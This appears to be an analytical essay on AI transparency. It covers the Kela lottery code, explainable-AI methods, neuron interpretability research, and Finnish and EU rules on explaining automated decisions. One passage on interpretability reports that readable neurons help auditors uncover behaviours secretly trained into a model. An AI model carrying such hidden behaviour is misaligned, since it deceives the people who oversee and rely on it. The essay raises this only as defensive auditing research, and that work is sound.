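The JulkICT deck shows how the duty to publish came about. In its bill, the government promised that Kela would test and publish the commands well before the draw, to ensure openness. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee wanted the law itself to require publication. The Swedish text of the act, *Lag om försök med basinkomst* (Finlands författningssamling, 2016), is dated 30 December 2016, two days before the experiment's first year began. The final wording required Kela to publish the commands before the experiment started, a looser deadline than the one in the bill.

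Most people gain very little from reading the code. One line sets a variable named REAOH to "PUOTOS", which means nothing to an outsider. Another part labels everybody V and then overwrites the label with K for those in the sample, so a beginner might think some people belong to both groups.

An expert gains more, and can see that the sampling method gives everyone on the list an equal chance, as the law requires. The program starts its random draw from the number of whole seconds since midnight, so there are only 86,400 possible starting numbers. Somebody could in theory try different seconds and keep a sample they liked. But the program also sorts the list and writes the starting number to a log, so an auditor with the list and the log could repeat the draw and get the same 2,000 people.

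The course team's argument overlooks that experts can check published code on the public's behalf. Parliament required publication for the sake of openness, but the course team judges it by whether people can understand the code. Publication can serve openness even if most people can't understand what is published, just as people who can't check a company's accounts still benefit when auditors can.

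The argument from experts holds only if somebody competent does the checking and the public has reason to believe them. Even then, the code does not show whether Kela left anyone off the list, or whether it ran the program only once. The course team rightly observes that even the exact algorithm reveals little to people without the data. This matters far more for a program that has learned from data, because the published training code might be short and clear while everything that decides a case is in the learned numbers. The lottery is an easy case because its code contains the whole procedure. For people who could not follow the code, it would have been enough to say that a computer drew 2,000 names from the list and that every name had the same chance.

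### Pictures, words and education

Rusanen lists visualisation, education in algorithmic literacy, and more familiar designs as ways to make systems easier to understand. Such designs can draw on theory of mind, people's ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. The course team adds interactive interfaces and verbal explanations.

A familiar presentation can mislead users, and it helps them only if it is also a correct translation. If a program reports that it "saw a panda", a user will expect it to cope with noise as a person would, but adversarial examples show that it may not. In a magazine article, Rusanen warns against assuming that machines classify as people do, even when they have learned from human labels.

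Visualisations have a similar problem. The course team notes that people in different cultures read them differently, so designers need to understand the visual language they use. Worse, a clear picture may not show anything the network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including ones that highlight the important parts of an input, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

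In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez collects some discouraging results on whether explanations help the people who receive them. In one study, maps highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer gave participants very little help in predicting its answers for new images. In another, participants who saw only counterfactual explanations did no better than those who saw no explanation, either at naming the decisive factor or at predicting the system's advice. Rule-based explanations helped participants name the factor but not predict the advice. A survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations found that only 36 included user studies.

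Páez would replace the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". For Páez, people understand a system if they can use their knowledge of it successfully, for example to predict what it will do, repair it or game it. This view comes partly from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, for whom understanding is the ability to draw correct what-if inferences. Rusanen gives no test for "you know what you are doing", and Páez's view would supply one. By that test, an official knows what they are doing with the benefit program if they can predict its answers to new applications and spot the ones it will get wrong.

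To bring about such understanding, Páez recommends surrogate models. If $f$ is the original model, a surrogate $M$ is a simpler one, such as a short decision tree, for which

$$M(x) \approx f(x)$$

A surrogate is always false to some degree, since a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. Páez accepts this and asks only that it be "true enough" for the purpose. But suppose a tree based on income and household size reproduces 95% of the benefit program's decisions, while the program relies on postcode in the other 5%. A caseworker who used the tree would predict most decisions correctly but miss the role of postcode, which a complaint might be about. Rusanen holds that a description must match a real mechanism. This is a stricter requirement than Páez's, and it seems right in this case.

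Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, distinguish comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, from enabledness, which is knowing how to do something. Páez's test does not distinguish the two. Each can be shallow or deep. Their example is a short program that prints a song about 99 bottles, with one bottle fewer in each verse. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that it prints the song, while someone with deep comprehension also sees how the countdown stops the loop and notices that the program will print "1 bottles". Changing the program to start the song at 77 takes only shallow enabledness, but correcting the grammar takes deep enabledness.

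This is more precise than Rusanen's list of roles. A citizen needs only a shallow comprehension of the Kela code, enough to know that it draws names at random. A legislator might need to comprehend fairly deeply what a random draw guarantees, but not be able to change a line of the code. A programmer needs deep enabledness. Knowing that the income figure was wrong is of little use to the refused applicant without knowing how to get it corrected.

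The course team suggests that algorithmic literacy could be the best practical means of making the boxes "less black for many people", but it offers no evidence for ranking literacy above the other remedies. Literacy would clearly help with the Kela code, where the only obstacle is the reader's knowledge. With a large neural network, it helps by letting people ask what data the system learned from or who has tested it. In San Pedro's terms, education improves a person's state of knowledge but does not change the floor. Even the engineers who build these networks, who are already highly literate, cannot trace the computation by hand.

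### Are deep networks still black boxes?

In 2020 the course team wrote that researchers seemed to assume it "highly unlikely" that anyone could make deep learning models fully transparent. The team added that many of the best models were black boxes "almost by definition". Work from late 2026 gives reason to revise part of this.

Much of the pessimism came from studying individual neurons, a network's small computing units. Many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. A well-known example is an image model's neuron that reacts to car fronts as well as to the faces of cats. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main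 job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Other results point the same way. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a description, a second model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the neuron from random text. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron adds the name John in response to triggers that look unrelated: texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and questions about who wrote the last of the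 four Gospels. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts depend on many neurons together, but those neurons generally stand for related concepts.

These are gains in decomposability, and they weaken Rusanen's old worry that the parts of some networks do nothing intelligible. They also count against Páez's claim that nobody has direct access to a network's hidden layers. Outsiders often lack such access, but Shone and Dunlap had enough to switch neurons off and move their outputs to other layers.

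The remark of 2020 still holds for simulatability, however, and it holds more strongly for larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or part of a word) if its prediction error is to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A person checking one neuron per second would need more than three days without sleep to check a single token in the largest model.

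Specialists gain most from readable neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons help an auditor discover behaviours that someone has hidden in a model through further training. An applicant would benefit only indirectly, through experts who examine the model on their behalf, as with the Kela code.

Experts themselves increasingly use AI to examine neural networks. Humphreys distinguished a fully automated science from a hybrid one, in which machines do part of the work but people still have to understand and evaluate it. The work of Tigges and colleagues is hybrid, since AI agents examined the neurons and people read the descriptions. A network might thus become transparent to another AI system while remaining essentially opaque to every human. People would then have to judge the descriptions without being able to trace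 the computation, and at best they could test whether the descriptions predict what the network does next.

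## Why should AI decisions be explained, and what explanation is enough?

MOOC.fi's *Transparency in AI*, the first page of the course's chapter on the subject, calls transparency "ethically neutral", meaning that it is not good in itself. In the course team's view, information about a system is worth having if it helps with some ethical problem. A benefits agency that publishes a thousand pages about its servers becomes more transparent, but this does not help the people it has refused.

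The same page also calls transparency an ideal, which seems to conflict with calling it neutral. The two claims can both be true if transparency is a neutral property of the system and the ideal is what people hope to achieve with it. In that case, how much transparency is enough depends on what it is for.

### Three reasons to want an explanation

The course team imagines an airport that uses a face recognition system called MYFACE for security. The system usually works perfectly, but one day it starts classifying ordinary travellers as potentially dangerous, and several innocent people are arrested. The team asks why it would matter to know what went wrong, then gives three general reasons for transparency and leaves readers to apply them to the airport.

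One reason to explain AI decisions is that decisions need to be justified. Good governance rules out arbitrary decisions, so the people affected should be able to find out why someone reached a decision and on what basis. In public administration, they must also be able to contest the decision and appeal. An arrested traveller would benefit much more from learning that MYFACE had matched them to a photograph of somebody else, and that the officers had no other evidence, than from learning the mathematics of face matching.

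The team also appeals to a right to know, which it bases on human rights. People need to know how others track them, and what others infer about them and how, or they lose some of their agency, freedom and privacy. This right also covers the thousands of travellers who walk past the camera without incident. They have no decision to appeal, but they may want to know that the airport scans their faces and what it compares them with. The team gives little argument for this right, and lawyers were still disputing whether European data protection law contained a right to an explanation.

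The last reason for explaining AI decisions is that people have a moral obligation to understand the consequences of their actions. Those who build or introduce a system have this obligation before anything goes wrong. The team rejects the excuse that nobody can yet understand what a system will do, but requires only "some reasonable level" of understanding and prediction.

Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, lists things that even careful developers may be unable to know, such as how a system will behave with different data and how it will affect society in the long run. Söderlund adds that developers can to some extent measure and manage this uncertainty. A reasonable level for MYFACE might therefore be an estimate of how often it flags the wrong person, and a rule that an officer checks each match before making an arrest.

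The team says all three grounds require sufficient information, but each requires different information. The traveller needs the facts of one case, the public needs a general account of the tracking, and the airport needs test results, so one document is unlikely to serve all three.

### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

For explaining single decisions, the course team considers a proposal from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an annual income of £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

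Let $f$ be the program, $x$ the applicant's data, and $d$ a measure of the distance between two sets of data. The explanation is then the altered data $x'$ that solve

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{approved}$$

Finding $x'$ doesn't require opening the black box. One can submit altered applications and see which ones the program approves.

Wachter and colleagues want counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. They stress that a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on outside facts and leaves out the program's internal logic. The dependence doesn't have to be sensible. In one of their examples, a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. It is true that without the star sign there would be no trust, and this explains the belief even if the belief is silly.

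For example, suppose a single person qualifies for a benefit with a monthly income of up to €1,500. (All the benefit figures here are invented.) A single applicant earns €1,700 a month, and the program refuses the application. The explanation would be: "We refused your application because your monthly income was €1,700. If it had been €1,500, we would have approved it." The smallest change that would reverse the decision is a €200 drop in monthly income.

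This is close to what the course team asks for, which is the maximum income and what would change if the applicant earned less. The applicant can check the income figure, compare the limit with the law, and apply again if their hours are cut. If the program follows a simple rule correctly, it's hard to see what else they would need.

A program that has learned from past decisions is harder to explain, because several changes might each reverse the same refusal. Perhaps this applicant would also have received the benefit with a different postcode. If so, and the agency mentions only income, its explanation is true but leaves out the fact that matters most for a complaint.

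Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and suggest choosing them partly by whether the person can change the factor involved. This criterion is sensible when the person wants advice but can be wrong when they want to complain. Nobody can change their country of birth, so a counterfactual about it is useless as advice, but a person who suspects discrimination would want to see it first.

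Counterfactuals would probably help the MYFACE travellers even less. The smallest change to a photograph that removes the match might be a pattern of noise that people can't see, like the noise that made a network classify pandas as gibbons.

### Income counted twice

The course team's own objection, on the University of Helsinki's page about the meaning of transparency, is that the right to know also applies when a system goes wrong. Finding the cause may then require Rusanen and Ylikoski's algorithm autopsy. The team adds that this "can't be done by only manipulating the inputs and outputs".

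Suppose a second applicant earns €900 a month and so qualifies easily. The program counts this salary twice, once from the application form and once from an income register, and rejects the application because the total is €1,800.

Someone who varies the income will find that the program approves the application once it falls to €750, because twice 750 is 1,500. The counterfactual explanation would be: "We refused your application because your monthly income was €900. If it had been €750, we would have approved it." This describes the program correctly but is terrible advice, because the applicant might give up paid work to get a benefit they are already entitled to.

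But anyone who knows the legal limit can still see from the outside test that the program applies half of it. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) describes similar algorithmic audits, in which auditors systematically analyse a system's results for bias and other discrepancies, often without any access to the system itself. Outsiders can therefore detect some errors, and even the counterfactual gives the applicant grounds for a complaint if the agency also states the legal limit.

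Finding the cause is harder. Compare two faulty programs, where $x$ is the applicant's income:

$$\text{A: approve if } 2x \le 1500 \qquad\qquad \text{B: approve if } x \le 750$$

Program A counts the income twice, while somebody typed the wrong limit into program B. Both programs give the same answer for every income, so an auditor who can vary only the income can't tell them apart. But they need different repairs, and different people may be responsible.

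With more inputs, the auditor could change the salary on the form and the salary in the register separately and discover that program A adds the two. So the course team's claim is too strong as a general rule, since changing inputs can sometimes reveal a cause. But this method cannot distinguish between faults that produce the same results for every input the auditor can change.

An auditor also cannot test a system that no longer exists. MYFACE worked well until one particular day. If the airport has since replaced a camera or reinstalled the software, the auditor will be testing a different system from the one that led to the arrests. To find out what changed, they need records of which version was running, with which settings and which photographs.

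An autopsy also involves what-if questions, but about the system's parts, such as whether the applicant would have received the benefit if the program had skipped the second addition. This applies Woodward's test to a mechanism, so the idea fits well with Rusanen's work on explanation, though the connection doesn't appear in the course.

An investigator can look for the faulty line in a program of hand-written rules. To illustrate a learned model, the course team uses a much simplified cat-recognition system that has learned two patterns. The model stores these patterns as numbers, but people can recognise and describe them. The team warns that the patterns in a real model can look much more complicated.

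### Reasons in Finnish administration

JulkICT's 2019 slides, by Rusanen and Juuso Ouli, divide transparency into traceability, explainability and informing the public, and list legal duties under each.

Traceability is an authority's ability to show what it did. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, an organisation that controls personal data must be able to show that it has followed the data protection principles, and must usually keep a record of how it processes the data. Finland's Information Management Act requires authorities to keep a register of cases, including their actions and the documents they handled at each stage.

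Explainability covers both how an explanation is worded and what it contains. The GDPR and Finland's Administrative Procedure Act require clear language, and Finnish law on digital services requires authorities to make their content understandable. An authority must usually give reasons for a decision, including the facts and evidence that influenced it and the legal provisions applied. For automated decisions, the GDPR also requires meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences for the person.

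The duty to inform the public rests largely on Finland's openness law, which gives everyone access to public documents and requires authorities to publish material about their services and how they decide cases. Some documents remain secret, such as those on the security arrangements of information systems.

The three categories overlap. For example, the slides include the reasons for a decision under both explainability and informing the public. Most of the duties apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

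The ordinary duty to give reasons works well for the applicant whose income the program counted twice. To give proper reasons, the agency would have to state that it compared an income of €1,800 with a limit of €1,500. Someone who earns €900 would notice the mistake. This statement is more useful than the counterfactual because it includes a step in the calculation. If a program has learned from thousands of past decisions, there may be no comparable step to report.

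### What the law requires now

Finland has mostly kept such programs from deciding cases alone. Its general rules on automated decisions by public authorities took effect on 1 May 2023. *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen julkisessa hallinnossa ja yleissääntely* (2022), a Ministry of Finance memo on the draft rules, explains the reasoning behind them.

Under the draft, an authority could automate a decision only if the case needed no individual discretion, or if an official exercised that discretion. The program also had to follow rules that people had derived from legislation, written down in ordinary language and approved in advance. The ministry concluded that this would probably exclude systems that change their own logic as they learn. It would also exclude deciding a new case only by statistically analyzing how authorities had decided similar ones, as the imagined benefit program does.

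The draft required authorities to record much of the evidence that an autopsy needs. They would have to keep records for at least five years showing which rules the process followed, which data it used and where a person took part. If they found an error that might affect decisions, they would have to correct it without delay and document its effect on decisions already made. They would also have to tell people that a decision was automated.

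These special rules would not apply if a person checked and approved the decision, so a learned program could still recommend refusals to an official. The ministry warned that such recommendations can hide discrimination, because officials generally trust them. The official would still have to give reasons, but might not know why the program had recommended a refusal.

European law has also changed since the course appeared. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. But in February 2025, in a credit profiling case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. As Söderlund explains, a company that claims a trade secret must now show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing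 interests.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to tell people about certain uses of AI, including chatbots, generated content and emotion recognition. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rule on generated content.

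AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies when an official acts on a program's recommendation, so it could partly fill the gap in the Finnish rules. EU or national law can make exceptions, which might matter for airport security.

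It is less clear when people can start to use this right. Before the EU amended the Act, Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) said Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), does not change the article, and the law firm Steptoe notes that dates the amendment does not address stay the same. But the amendment postpones the rules for classifying the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, an agency could argue that nobody can rely on it before then. For systems that public authorities already use by that date, the compliance deadline is 2 August 2030.

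People can also dispute what "main elements of the decision" means. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, says the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. This seems the right standard for decisions about individuals. By that standard, telling the applicant that €750 would have been low enough is not enough unless the agency also gives the legal limit, but telling them that it counted €1,800 is sufficient because it exposes the error.

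### The risks of openness

The MOOC.fi course text *Transparency and the risks of openness* argues that too much openness in the wrong context can do harm, and that society also needs ways to prevent abuse. It concludes that people will have to find a balance between transparency and security, but does not say where that balance lies.

Söderlund warns that users who know how a system works may manipulate it, that published training data may expose private information, and that competitors may profit from a company's work. If the airport published MYFACE's exact settings, a wanted person might learn how to avoid a match.

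But these are mainly reasons against telling everyone. They are weak reasons against telling an innocent traveller that the system confused them with someone else, or against letting an inspector examine the whole system in confidence. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls such confidential access "qualified transparency". Söderlund adds that companies sometimes use secrecy to avoid scrutiny, and an inspector with full access can check for this. The course team's "balance" suggests a single choice between more and less openness, but the agency or airport can often give different people different information.

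### Who can act on an explanation?

Aula and Erkkilä doubt that transparency achieves as much as its supporters hope. They argue that it often makes individual problems visible without providing "a tangible mechanism of accountability". Most citizens lack the knowledge or resources to challenge an algorithmic decision, and exposing a harmful practice may change nothing if it is legal. Public bodies also often depend on private suppliers that treat technical details as business secrets, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a mistake.

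They also distinguish accountability from trust. In one experiment, explanations increased citizens' trust in algorithmic government more than access to the code did. This is useful for an authority that wants people to accept its systems, but people can trust an untrustworthy system. Selective openness may even give them a false sense of security.

These criticisms are weaker against the justification of decisions than against the right to know. The course team already ties justification to contesting and appealing decisions, which are ways to hold an authority to account. But it doesn't say what people could do after learning that a company draws inferences about them.

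One study in Söderlund's thesis examined how insurers answered individuals' questions about automated decisions. The answers were typically vague and incomplete, Polish and Dutch companies often cited business confidentiality, and a few companies never replied. It was unclear whether the law obliged these insurers to explain the logic of their systems, so vague answers were not necessarily illegal. But the study suggests that a right to ask is of little use if companies can decide what counts as an answer.

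Even a person who gets a clear answer usually can't check whether it is true, or see harms that appear only across many cases. Söderlund therefore concludes that access for oversight bodies matters more than transparency for individuals, although individual rights remain relevant. But Söderlund also finds that enforcement of the GDPR has been weak in many member states, and that authorities need money, expertise and independence to use their powers.

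The double-counted income shows why oversight still depends on individuals. An inspector who reads the file sees an income of €1,800 and a refusal that would be correct for that income. Only the applicant is likely to know at once that the figure is wrong. The applicant cannot tell whether the program has made the same mistake with anyone else, but after one complaint, an inspector with access to the records could search for every case in which it added the same salary twice.
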